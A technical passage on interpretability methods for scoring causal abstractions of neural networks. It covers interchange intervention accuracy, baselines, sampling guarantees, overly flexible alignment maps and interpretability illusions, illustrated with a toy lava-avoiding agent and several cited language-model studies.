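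To test what the agent would do if it expected no danger throughout its approach, the experimenter has to patch every step. A value recorded from the source run may not fit later steps, because by the third step the patched agent may stand in a square that run never visited. One solution is to build a new source at each step from the patched agent's current situation, and to run the agent through the same recent history with only the lava or the boots changed. The site then receives the value it would have had at that square without the danger, and the account has to predict the whole sequence of moves with $D_t = 0$ at every step.

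## Scoring partial and approximate abstractions

Trained networks seldom meet the commuting condition exactly. If a patched agent's behavior matches the prediction account in 83% of trials, the experimenter still has to decide whether the agent turned because it predicted death.

### From a yes-or-no condition to a number

Geiger and colleagues turn the commuting condition into a score by having the experimenter make four choices:

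1. A similarity function compares two states of the account. One is the translated result of patching the network, and the other is what the account computes for the matching intervention.
2. A probability distribution sets how often each intervention occurs in the test.
3. A statistic, such as the mean, reduces all the comparisons to one number.
4. A cutoff $\eta$ decides the verdict. If the number is above $\eta$, the account is an $\eta$-approximate abstraction of the network. (If the function measures distance, the number has to be below the cutoff.)

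In the notation of the commuting condition, the score is

$$\mathbb{S}_{I \sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)),\ \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)})\big)\big].$$

Their example compares ordinary addition with an account that handles only multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the detailed model gives 42, which translates to 40, but the account adds 10 and 20 and gets 30. The account is wrong by 10 whenever the units digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The score is 4.5 with distance as the comparison and the mean as the statistic. The account is right 55% of the time if we count matches instead, and the score is 10 if we take the largest error.

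IIA is the case in which the similarity is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 when they don't, and the statistic is the mean. It ignores every variable except the output. The earlier test that separates a forecast of death from a decision to turn relied on the rule $F = 1 - D$, where $F$ is the world model's prediction that the episode continues. If the experimenter scores only the agent's move, a site that encodes the decision rather than the forecast can get a perfect IIA. The score includes the test only if $F$ counts as an output alongside the move.

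Plain IIA also weights every miss equally. *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, lets the researcher choose the distance measure, so someone who cares about predicting height but not gender can give gender a weight of zero. For a lava agent, walking into lava when the account predicts a turn could reasonably count as a larger miss than a needless detour.

The distance has to compare states of the account, not activations, because a small difference in activations can become a large difference in the account. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* bounds an account's error on a real network when the account exactly fits a simplified network whose activations are always within $\alpha$ of the real one's. The error is at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest factor by which translating activations into the account's terms stretches a difference. In the toy agent,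 which turns if $z_1 - z_2$ exceeds 0.5, the values 0.499 and 0.501 lead to different moves. A gap of 0.002 in the activations becomes a gap of 1 in $T$, so $k$ is at least 500 and the bound is useless.

### Averages and worst cases

The main definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* uses the largest distance instead of the mean. An account is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most $\alpha$ across all permitted interventions and situations. When $\alpha = 0$, the definition is the same as the exact condition.

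Probabilistic models also allow versions in between. One averages the distance over situations for each intervention, then takes the largest average. Another takes the highest probability, across interventions, that the distance exceeds some size $\beta$, which suits a researcher who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

The table shows three of these statistics for the toy agent, counting a miss as a distance of 1. For the middle column, we average the distances over the four bases for each source and report the largest average.

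| Site | Mean over 16 pairs | Worst source, averaged over bases | Worst single pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death head | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $z_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $z_1 - z_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For both failing sites, a source with lava and no boots gives the worst result. When the source has $D = 1$, the death head matches the account for only one of the four bases, so "set the forecast to death" usually fails there, although the mean suggests that the site is right most of the time. The last column gives the death head and $z_1$ the same score because the worst case over yes-or-no outcomes can only be 0 or 1, so one miss in a million trials counts the same as a miss every time.

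Whether a safety claim needs a worst-case score depends on how people will use it. Suppose an operator wants a stop switch that sets $D$ to 1 whenever the agent nears a hazard. If the switch fails only in one kind of corridor, which supplies 1% of the test pairs, the mean score is 99%, but the switch fails every time the agent enters such a corridor. The operator therefore needs a bound over all situations. A researcher who only wants to know whether the forecast is usually what makes the agent turn can use the mean, as long as the test situations resemble the ones the claim is about.

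The worst case can also be too strict, because a high-level intervention often has many low-level versions, some of which never arise. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives the example of setting a room to 70°F, which nobody takes to include superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. The paper therefore uses a distribution over the ways someone might carry out the intervention. Interchange interventions on the lava agent have a similar effect, because they copy only values that the site takes on real inputs.

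Random trials cannot establish a worst case. If a failing corridor accounts for one pair in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 pairs will miss it about 74% of the time. The toy agent allows a worst-case claim because we can run all 16 pairs. For a trained agent, the experimenter would need a proof, a complete list of situations, or a deliberate search for failures.

### Scores for patches that do nothing

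When most trials are easy, a raw average overstates how well an account fits the agent. In the toy example, patching the death head doesn't change the move, yet the result still matches the prediction account in 10 of the 16 pairs. An agent that always walks forward never avoids lava, but it matches 12 pairs, as many as $z_1$, because the account predicts a turn in only four.

Both baselines depend on how common danger is. If a fraction $p$ of the inputs has $D = 1$ and the experimenter draws base and source independently, a patch that does nothing matches whenever the two have the same $D$, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. An agent that always makes the more common move matches with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, which is always at least as high. In the toy, $p = 1/4$ gives 10/16 and 12/16. If lava without boots makes up one step in 20, the baselines are 90.5% and 95%, so an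 IIA of 97% on such a sample is only two percentage points above the higher baseline.

To correct for this, we can rescale the score $s$ so that the baseline $b$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\frac{s - b}{1 - b}.$$

$z_1$ matched in 12 of 16 pairs, so it scores $(12-10)/(16-10) = 1/3$ against the patch that does nothing and $(12-12)/(16-12) = 0$ against the agent that always walks forward. The 97% in the last paragraph becomes 0.68 against the first baseline and 0.40 against the second.

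| | Death head | Always forward | $z_1$ | $z_1 - z_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches, all 16 pairs | 10 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Matches, 6 pairs where $D$ differs | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Corrected against doing nothing | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Corrected against always forward | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches, 4 pairs with a predicted turn | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Matches, 12 pairs with no predicted turn | 9 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
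| Mean of the last two rates | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

The two corrections disagree about $z_1$ because each baseline benefits from the rarity of danger in a different way. The last row removes that advantage by giving predicted turns and predicted non-turns equal weight, so both baselines score exactly 0.50. On that scale $z_1$ scores 0.67, a corrected score of 1/3. That seems fair for a lava record that someone has mistaken for a forecast of death, since patching it does change the move, though often not in the predicted way.

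If the experimenter keeps only the six pairs where base and source differ in $D$, a patch that does nothing scores 0. But with two possible moves, a patch that always reversed the agent's move would match all six. That patch would fail on all of the other ten pairs, where the patch should make no difference under the account, so the experimenter should report results for both groups.

### Four accounts of a price decision

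In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) scored rival explanations of a language model's behaviour against baselines. They prompted Alpaca, which has 7 billion parameters, to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time on brackets between $2.50 and $7.50 wide. It made more errors on narrower or wider brackets, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain there.

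They compared four accounts, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- In the left-boundary account, the model stores whether the price is above the lower limit, and the output step checks the upper limit.
- In the two-boundary account, it stores one yes-or-no value for each limit.
- In the midpoint account, it stores the middle of the bracket and compares the price's distance from it with half the bracket's width.
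- In the bracket account, it stores the two limits together as one interval.

Suppose the base is the bracket above with a price of $3.50, and the source has a price below its own lower limit. Under the two-boundary account, copying the source's lower-limit check into the base should change the answer from yes to no.

Choosing the subspace size for DAS by hand could take 1,024 searches for a vector of 1,024 numbers. Wu and colleagues made the size learnable. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of it comes from the source, and training gradually sharpens the weights into a clean boundary between the coordinates that are replaced and those that aren't. The rotation alone had 16.8 million parameters. They fitted the rotation and weights at seven layers, on every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best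 of three runs. As a control, they also fitted them on the token just before the price, where the model can't yet have compared the price with anything.

The left-boundary and two-boundary accounts reached an IIA at or above 0.85, the model's own accuracy. The midpoint and bracket accounts peaked at around 0.72. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, the two boundary accounts scored about 0.50 and the other two about 0.60. The second baseline is higher because copying a midpoint or a bracket changes the right answer less often.

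If we take the random rotation as the floor and 0.85 as the ceiling, the two boundary accounts score 1 and the other two score about 0.48. This rescaling widens the gap, but 0.48 is still well above zero, so the rejected accounts must overlap with what the model does. The two boundary accounts are compatible, because dropping the upper-limit check from the two-boundary account gives the left-boundary account. A network that fits the two-boundary account should therefore also fit the left-boundary one.

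The ceiling of 0.85 is approximate. Wu and colleagues note that IIA sometimes exceeds the model's accuracy, because a patch can replace a bad internal state with a better one. For the lava agent, a simple precaution is to first measure how often the unpatched agent does what the account predicts. If it turns at only 95% of dangerous squares, patching at any site is unlikely to score much higher.

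### Accounts that hold on some inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an account that passes 70% of its trials is mostly right or completely misleading. The average alone isn't enough to tell, because it doesn't show which trials failed.

Researchers trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and proposed seven accounts of what a layer might hold: one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the full total. For the base 2 + 3 + 4 and the source 5 + 1 + 7, copying "the sum of the first two" from the source to the base should give 6 + 4 = 10, while copying "the third number" should give 2 + 3 + 7 = 12. Using DAS, they could locate each separate number up to layer 4, but only the full total at layer 11. In between, every account except the full total had an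 intermediate score, which suggests that the same layer was further along in the addition for some inputs than for others.

The account with only the full total fits perfectly at every layer but explains nothing, for the same reason that copying DreamerV3's whole latent state does. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model and define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial accounts. Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength.

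Their combined account uses different variables for different inputs. They first compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of every account on every pair of inputs, in both directions. For each account, they sort the inputs by how often the account succeeds on them, then add them to a set one by one for as long as the average IIA within the set stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest set to its account and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end are assigned to the trivial model.

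They also tested the method on 64 Boolean formulas. At 100% faithfulness, single accounts covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. The advantage of combining accounts was largest for thresholds between 0.9 and 1. At an IIA threshold of 0.8, both single and combined accounts covered every input. A lava agent might also need a combined account, for instance if it forecasts death on unfamiliar maps and relies on a learned reflex on familiar ones.

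But Pîslar and colleagues choose the sets after seeing which trials succeed, and a set chosen that way may have no description beyond "the inputs where it worked". Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add a step that addresses this. Their method has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model gets right, so that the model's own mistakes don't count against the account.
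2. Find a candidate site with DAS or a similar method.
3. Draw a graph with one node per input, connecting two inputs if patching matches the account in both directions. Then search for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In Li and colleagues' first test, GPT-2 small learned the rule "$o_1$ and $o_2$, or else $o_3$", where each $o$ is a simple comparison between tokens. They looked for a site that carried the final answer and found a candidate at layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. The largest bucket consisted mostly of inputs for which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, where the answer is $o_3$. The site carried $o_3$ rather than the full answer. The score supports this reading. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, a site that holds exactly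 $o_3$ would match the account for the full answer in $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 81\%$ of trials. A score of 0.78 is therefore about what we would expect from a nearly perfect alignment with $o_3$. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on "$o_1$ and $o_2$" and recovered the rest of the rule.

The toy lava agent shows the same thing on four inputs. If we treat $z_1$ as the forecast of death, the connected pairs form a chain: lava without boots, clear floor without boots, clear floor with boots, lava with boots. Cutting the chain in the middle separates the inputs into two buckets, one without boots and one with them. $z_1$ never fails within a bucket, but it fails in half of the trials between buckets. The split shows that the lava record leaves out whether the agent has boots.

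A bucket can also have perfect faithfulness and be uninformative. The death head has no effect on the move, yet it matches the account on every pair drawn from the three safe situations, because the move should not change for any of those pairs. By the definition of strength above, the death head would explain 75% of inputs at 100% faithfulness. We can avoid this by requiring the variable to take more than one value inside the bucket, and by computing a separate baseline for each bucket from a patch that does nothing.

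That check separates the other two results of Li and colleagues. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The account's one variable was the position of that clause. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were connected, but the account worked well for clauses near the start and the end. A simple rule that selected positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 gave an IIA of 90%, and a classifier using the model's internal features reached 98%. Because the position varies inside this bucket, a patch that did nothing would match only when base and source asked about the same position.

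In the other experiment, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a representation of the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, while the IIA within buckets was around 98%. But each bucket consisted almost entirely of cities with one language, English in one case and Spanish in another. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so a patch that did nothing would produce much the same pattern of scores. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages without representing language in general. The high scores within buckets do not support even this limited conclusion, though the classifier's 90% accuracy on new cities shows that the grouping is stable.

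### Sampling error and repeated looks

A trained agent has too many situations to test every pair, so the IIA is an estimate from a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as a standard problem in statistics. The experimenter states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, draws $n$ trials at random from them, and gives each a score between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample mean is then within

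$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true mean. At 95% confidence, 738 trials are enough for a margin of 0.05, while 16 random trials would give a margin of 0.34. The trials have to be independent. All the possible pairs among 100 saved situations make 9,900 trials, but they carry far less information than 9,900 fresh pairs.

The formula holds only if the experimenter fixes $n$ in advance. Someone who checks after every 100 trials and stops once the interval clears the cutoff has many chances to stop on a lucky run. Asiaee replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability $1-\delta$, all contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. After 1,000 trials its margin is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the fixed interval.

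A sharper version uses betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether the next result will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ units is at most $\delta$. The method therefore rules out any $m$ at which the gambler reaches that amount. It excludes wrong values quickly when results barely vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials.

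Asiaee applied the method to a small network that recognises handwritten digits and to reduced versions of it that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each trial swapped a random subset of the kept units between two images and compared the outputs of the full and reduced networks. The table shows the estimated IIA when each unit had a 50% or a 10% chance of being swapped.

| How the reduced network was made | 50% swapped | 10% swapped |
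|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 |

None of the three versions could be certified at 0.90 when half the units were swapped, but all three could when a tenth were swapped, including the one with randomly chosen units. The guarantee covers the average score only for the stated mix of interventions. It doesn't establish whether the account captures the causal structure at all, which Asiaee describes as an identification question that more trials can't answer.

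To compare rival accounts, Asiaee recommends running both on the same trials and computing an interval for the difference in their scores. At 50% swapping, the estimated difference between merged and randomly chosen units was 0.033. The simple method's margin of 0.067 was too wide to show which version was better, but the betting method's margin of 0.016 was narrow enough. The same design would suit a comparison of the prediction and reflex accounts of a lava agent.

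The experimenter may also want to run more of the kinds of trials that have been failing. A plain average over such a sample would be too low, so Asiaee weights each result to correct for how much more or less often the intervention came up than in the stated mix. Sampling this way finds failures faster, but it is a poor way to certify a high score. In one case it took 131 trials to certify a result that needed 64 with ordinary sampling.

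Searching for a site and testing it on the same trials causes a larger error. If each of the 60 combinations of site, time step and subspace size in the earlier example has a true IIA of 0.75 and is tested on 200 trials, the best will score about 0.82 by luck alone. An ordinary 95% interval around that score runs from about 0.77 to 0.87, which excludes the true value. The interval is valid for a site chosen beforehand, but this site was chosen because its score was high.

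A standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With 60 candidates, the margin from the formula above grows from 0.10 to 0.14, and the interval includes 0.75 again. DAS uses gradient descent to search a continuous range of rotations, so there is no number of candidates to divide by. The experimenter can instead use the earlier split by map and freeze the rotation before scoring it. The guarantee then applies to that one frozen alignment, however the experimenter found it.

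### Graded scores and the missing cutoff

A graded score avoids the sudden jump in IIA at the point where a turn becomes the agent's likelier move. One option, which Asiaee uses for activation patching, measures how far the patch moves the behaviour from its value on the base towards its value in a reference run:

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{base}}}{g_{\text{reference}} - g_{\text{base}}},$$

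with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For the toy agent with a soft threshold, the base value is 0.02 and the reference value is 0.98. The patch that raised the probability of a turn to 0.31 scores 0.30, and the patch that raised it to 0.69 scores 0.70, where IIA gave them 0 and 1.

This score includes a baseline, since a patch that does nothing gets 0. But when base and reference agree, the denominator is zero, so the score is undefined for pairs used to check whether a patch leaves the move unchanged. Those pairs need a distance between the two sets of action probabilities instead. Clipping the score to between 0 and 1 also hides patches that overshoot or shift the probabilities in the wrong direction.

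The choice of measure can affect the verdict. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Asiaee found that counting matches and comparing output probabilities gave similar results when the patches swapped few units. When they swapped 50% of the units, counting matches gave 0.674 and comparing probabilities gave 0.578, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. An experimenter who tries several measures and reports the most favorable one is also searching over candidates.

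None of these scores has an agreed cutoff. Geiger and colleagues do not set a value for $\eta$. Pîslar and colleagues report results at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, and Asiaee tests against 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Li and colleagues require 98% inside a bucket, and Wu and colleagues compare their scores with the model's own accuracy. These numbers come from different tasks and mixes of interventions, so 0.9 in one study may be easier to reach than 0.7 in another.

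An experimenter can instead set the cutoff before running any trials by calculating what a site would score if a rival account of it were exactly true. On the toy's 16 pairs, a pure lava record scores 0.75 when tested as a forecast of death, so a claim that the site holds the forecast requires a confidence interval whose lower end is above 0.75. With a fixed sample size and an observed score of 0.85, that takes 185 random trials. Drawing pairs with both lava and boots more often lowers the lava record's expected score, which makes the same observed score stronger evidence for the forecast.

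## How a high score can mislead

A confidence interval that lies entirely above the cutoff guards against a high score that is due to chance. But a patch can also consistently produce the predicted move for reasons that have little to do with how the agent normally chooses, and running more trials then makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Alignment maps that can fit anything

The alignment map is the only part of the test that learns from data. Gradient descent trains it to reproduce the account's predictions, so a flexible enough map can supply those predictions itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If nothing limits the map, interchange interventions will confirm any account that solves a task on any network that solves the same task. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

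- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of digital images and of text.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output results from at least one hidden state.
- The network has room for the account's variables in the right order, with at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

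DreamerV3 may violate the second assumption, because two different images can receive the same discrete code. All five assumptions are plausible for many other networks, at least approximately.

The toy agent shows how the proof works. If its four situations are numbered 1 to 4, the map can translate the latent state of situation $k$ into the pair $(k, k)$. Either number alone identifies the situation and so determines the value of any variable that depends on lava and boots. Copying the first number from source $s$ into base $b$ gives $(s, b)$. When $s$ and $b$ differ, no situation produces this pair, so the agent's ordinary behaviour doesn't determine which latent state it stands for. The experimenter can choose any latent state on the side of the actor's threshold that gives the move the account predicts for that base and source. Doing this for all 12 such pairs gives 16 matches out of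 16, whatever variable the account proposes.

The general proof does the same thing layer by layer, building a map that is a lookup table of the account's predictions. There are always enough real numbers to do this, because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are uncountable. The third assumption guarantees that some hidden state produces each answer the account requires.

Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps to see whether gradient descent would find such alignments. They used reversible neural networks, which can run backwards to recover a hidden state after the swap. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations reproduced the earlier finding that the checks are hard to locate in the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the account with both checks and the account with only the first check each scored close to 100% in every layer, including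 the third. With the most flexible map, even a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, scored more than 80%, where chance is about 50%.

A further experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with a phrase like "Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with the other name. The account has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, the IIA was perfect for untrained models of every size, although only the two larger ones learn the task when trained. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, but the model only began to answer correctly around step 3,000. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

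One reply is that such maps memorise their training data. In the main runs, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test set, but the same names did. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even the complex map could not align the untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high. Testing with new names therefore separated the trained network from the untrained one, which the original test had not done. It does not show that every alignment in the trained network is correct, because that network already has the answer somewhere in its activations, and a flexible map may be able to use it to fit many different accounts.

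Geiger, Harding and Icard add that an alignment can exist in theory without being learnable, and that reversible networks with many layers sometimes failed to learn the required interventions. For example, the account that stores the first object scored near 50% with every kind of map. But Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the object's identity seems to be present in the hidden states.

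Another reply is to allow only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, the rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as a test's score should. But a rotation can miss variables stored along curves, such as the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in their title.

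An experimenter can measure how much of the score comes from the map by repeating the fit on an untrained copy of the lava agent, and again on the trained agent with a scrambled account. Both repeats use the same map, the same amount of data and the same number of steps. The scrambled account replaces $D$ with a random yes or no for each situation, and the map has to make the agent turn whenever the source's label is yes. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks of this kind for probes in 2019. If the prediction account scores 0.96 on unseen grids and the scrambled one scores 0.93, nearly all of the score comes from the map. If the scrambled account stays near chance, the map is at least not flexible enough to impose an arbitrary rule.

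### Patches that act through an idle pathway

A high score can mislead even when the map is restricted to a single direction, because one direction can combine two parts of the state that the agent never connects.

Suppose the toy actor receives two more units besides the records $z_1$ and $z_2$. Unit $p$ is a death flag, 1 at lava without boots and 0 otherwise, and the actor ignores it. Unit $q$ is 0 in every situation, but the actor would respond if it changed, because it turns when

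$$z_1 - z_2 + 4q > 0.5.$$

Patching $p$ alone or $q$ alone never changes the move, so each scores 10 out of 16, the same as a patch that does nothing. Patching the direction halfway between them can change the move. Copying from a situation with lava and no boots into one with a clear floor raises both units by 0.5, which adds 2 to the actor's total, and the agent turns. Copying from a safe situation into one with lava and no boots lowers $q$ to −0.5, and the agent walks into the lava. With this patch, all 16 pairs match the prediction account, even though in every unpatched run the agent decides by $z_1 - z_2$ and $q$ contributes nothing.

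Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described this effect in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, summarise the dispute that followed. Makelov's group held that such a patch is unfaithful because it uses the null space, the part of the state that has no effect on the output. Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that a faithful representation can overlap with the null space of later layers too, so the overlap proves nothing by itself. (Geiger signed both papers.)

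The reply is right that a correct patching direction can overlap with the null space. An agent might write its forecast of death equally into two units, of which the actor reads only one. The forecast then lies along the diagonal between the two units, and half of that diagonal is in the null space, because the actor doesn't read the second unit. Patching the diagonal is still the correct intervention, because it copies the forecast as the agent wrote it.

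The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by patching only the part of the direction that the actor reads. In the two-unit agent, that part carries the forecast, so the move still changes. In the agent with $p$ and $q$, that part is $q$, which has the same value in every source, so the effect disappears. In DreamerV3, one can make this split by separating the directions that the actor's first weight matrix maps to zero, or nearly to zero, from the rest.

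The remaining disagreement is about what the experiment should establish. The halfway direction does control the agent, which is enough for someone who only wants a way to make it turn. By Woodward's standard, it is even a cause of the move. But the lava sentence is about a turn that happened without any patch, and the pathway through $q$ was inactive in that run. I think the patch should count as a false positive for that claim.

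*Parasite Features* shows that the pathway need not always be idle. A patch can link a direction that separates the inputs by some property to one that steers the output but that the model uses for something else. The 2026 experiments began with a deliberately absurd account of a language model, Pythia-1B, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. A fitted map nevertheless made the verb's number follow the subject's gender, including on held-out sentences.

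The map was a rotation followed by a small linear transformation of two coordinates, and the paper proves when a linear map can do this. Let every state lie at least $\delta_d$ from the dividing point along the separating direction, on the side that matches its property, and let states with the same property differ by at most $w$. Along the steering direction, let the output change at $\pm\delta_s$, let states reach at most $m$ from zero, and let none come closer than $g$ to a threshold. The patch multiplies a difference along the separating direction by some factor $k$ and adds the result along the steering direction. A swap between the two groups has to push the state past the threshold, so $k$ must exceed $(m+\delta_s)/2\delta_d$. A swap within a group must leave the output alone, so $k$ must stay below $g/w$. A suitable $k$ exists if

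$$\frac{g}{w} > \frac{m+\delta_s}{2\delta_d}.$$

With $\delta_d = 1$, $w = 0.2$, $\delta_s = 1$, $m = 2$ and $g = 1$, any factor between 1.5 and 5 works. The inequality does not depend on whether the model ever uses the property for that output. A rotation is safer because, if base and source agree along the steering direction, a one-dimensional patch can carry over at most half of the difference, as with $p$ and $q$. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

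In a DreamerV3-style agent, the continue predictor has to recognise death from the latent state, so some direction in that state is likely to separate deadly situations from safe ones. The actor has to turn at walls, so some direction is also likely to make it turn. If the agent avoids lava by reflex, a fitted patch could still link these two directions and turn the agent through the machinery it uses for walls.

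The absurd grammar rule is harmless, since nobody would propose it as an explanation. The carried one in addition is a more serious case. The group had not found it in Llama-3.1-8B with any rotation, but did with the slightly richer map, which worked best in layer 20. To test whether the model used the two-dimensional subspace found this way, they removed all of it. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums was 98.8%, against 99.1% without the removal and 99.12% on average when they removed random two-dimensional subspaces. The model can evidently add without the subspace. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the group treats the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use it.

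They also mapped the subspace by setting the state to each point and recording the output. For number agreement, which the model really performs, the unpatched sentences already lay in the region that produces their own output. For the two parasitic cases, unpatched inputs of both kinds lay together in a region where the patch changed little, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. A lava experimenter can run the same two checks. In the toy agent with $p$ and $q$, deadly and safe situations both have $q = 0$, and removing both units leaves all four moves unchanged.

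### Several accounts with perfect scores

Even without a misleading patch, more than one account can get a perfect score. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and Peyrard showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several of the network's subspaces. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that a given account can align with a given network in more than one way.

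The toy agent is small enough that we can count every account with one yes-or-no variable $V$ that depends on lava and boots, and a rule that computes the move from lava, boots and $V$. There are seven ways to split the four situations into a group with $V = 1$ and a group with $V = 0$, ignoring which group gets which label. For each split, the agent's ordinary behaviour fixes the rule in four cases and leaves it free in the four cases where a patch has changed $V$, so there are 16 possible rules per split and 112 accounts in total. Seven of these ignore $V$ and make identical predictions, which leaves 106 different sets of predictions for the 16 pairs.

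With an unrestricted map, the lookup-table construction gives all 106 a perfect score. With a one-dimensional rotated swap, a check of every angle shows that only six can get one. We already know three of these: the forecast of death, the lava record and the boots record. A fourth belongs to a direction that has no effect.

The other two accounts are strange. In one, $V$ is 1 only at lava with boots, and an agent without boots turns whenever $V$ is 1. Swaps along the direction 26 degrees from $z_1$ towards $z_2$ match this account in all 16 pairs. For example, when the base is a clear floor without boots and the source is lava with boots, the patched difference $z_1 - z_2$ is 0.62, just above the actor's threshold of 0.5, and the agent turns.

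Graded scores show the problem with this account. With the soft threshold from earlier, that patch gives a probability of turning of 0.72, whereas the unpatched agent turns at real lava with a probability of 0.98. Patching $z_1 - z_2$ for the forecast of death reproduces 0.98 and 0.02 exactly. Every direction within 15 degrees of $z_1 - z_2$ also matches all 16 pairs, but these small rotations don't change the conclusion about the agent.

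Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments include a trained network with the same problem. The network judges three pairs of objects, and the right answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. In one account, the network stores whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then combines the two with "or". In the other, it stores whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair matches, then combines the two with "and". Neither account's variables can be worked out from the other's. When the middle pair differs, both variables in the first account are 0, so they don't show whether an outer pair matched. The second account's variables don't show which outer pair matched. With rotations, the two accounts scored differently, particularly in later layers, where the first account's score approached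 50%. With a ten-layer reversible map, both scored almost perfectly.

Two accounts can both score perfectly without contradicting each other, as the forecast of death and the two records showed in the toy agent. Here, a network that kept all three checks separately could support both accounts. Before calling them rivals, one should look for a more detailed account that implies both and test it directly.

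If two accounts pass and no finer account does, the experimenter has to find an intervention for which the two predict different results, or claim only what they share. It helps to write down several accounts in advance and to give each the same map, sites and amount of fitting. When one account passes at two sites, patching both with opposite values shows how the sites relate. If the earlier site feeds the later one, the agent's move should follow the value at the later site, and the two results describe one pathway. If the move follows neither site consistently, the account needs a second variable.

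### Patched states that the agent never reaches

Most of the tests so far put the agent into internal states that no real situation produces. Patching the direction $z_1 - z_2$ in the toy agent gives a natural state in only 8 of the 16 pairs, and in only 2 of the 6 pairs where $D$ differs. For example, copying its value from clear floor into lava gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, though in real situations each record is always 0 or 1.

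Training doesn't constrain what the actor does there, and the verdict can depend on that behavior. The table compares three actors that make the same move in all four situations.

| The agent turns if | Matches, all 16 pairs | Matches, 8 pairs with a natural patched state |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1 - z_2 > 0.5$ | 16 | 8 |
| $z_1 > 0.5$ and $z_2 < 0.5$ | 14 | 8 |
| $z_1 > 0.4$ and $z_2 < 0.6$ | 12 | 8 |

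All the misses occur in states the agent never visits. An experimenter who saw only the scores might conclude that the first agent forecasts death and the third does not, even though the two differ only in how they treat half-values that never arise.

Dropping the unnatural pairs doesn't solve this, because in each of the eight natural pairs the patched state is identical to the base's or the source's state, so the trial only repeats an unpatched run. With two records and four situations, any patch that separates what normally goes together produces an unnatural state.

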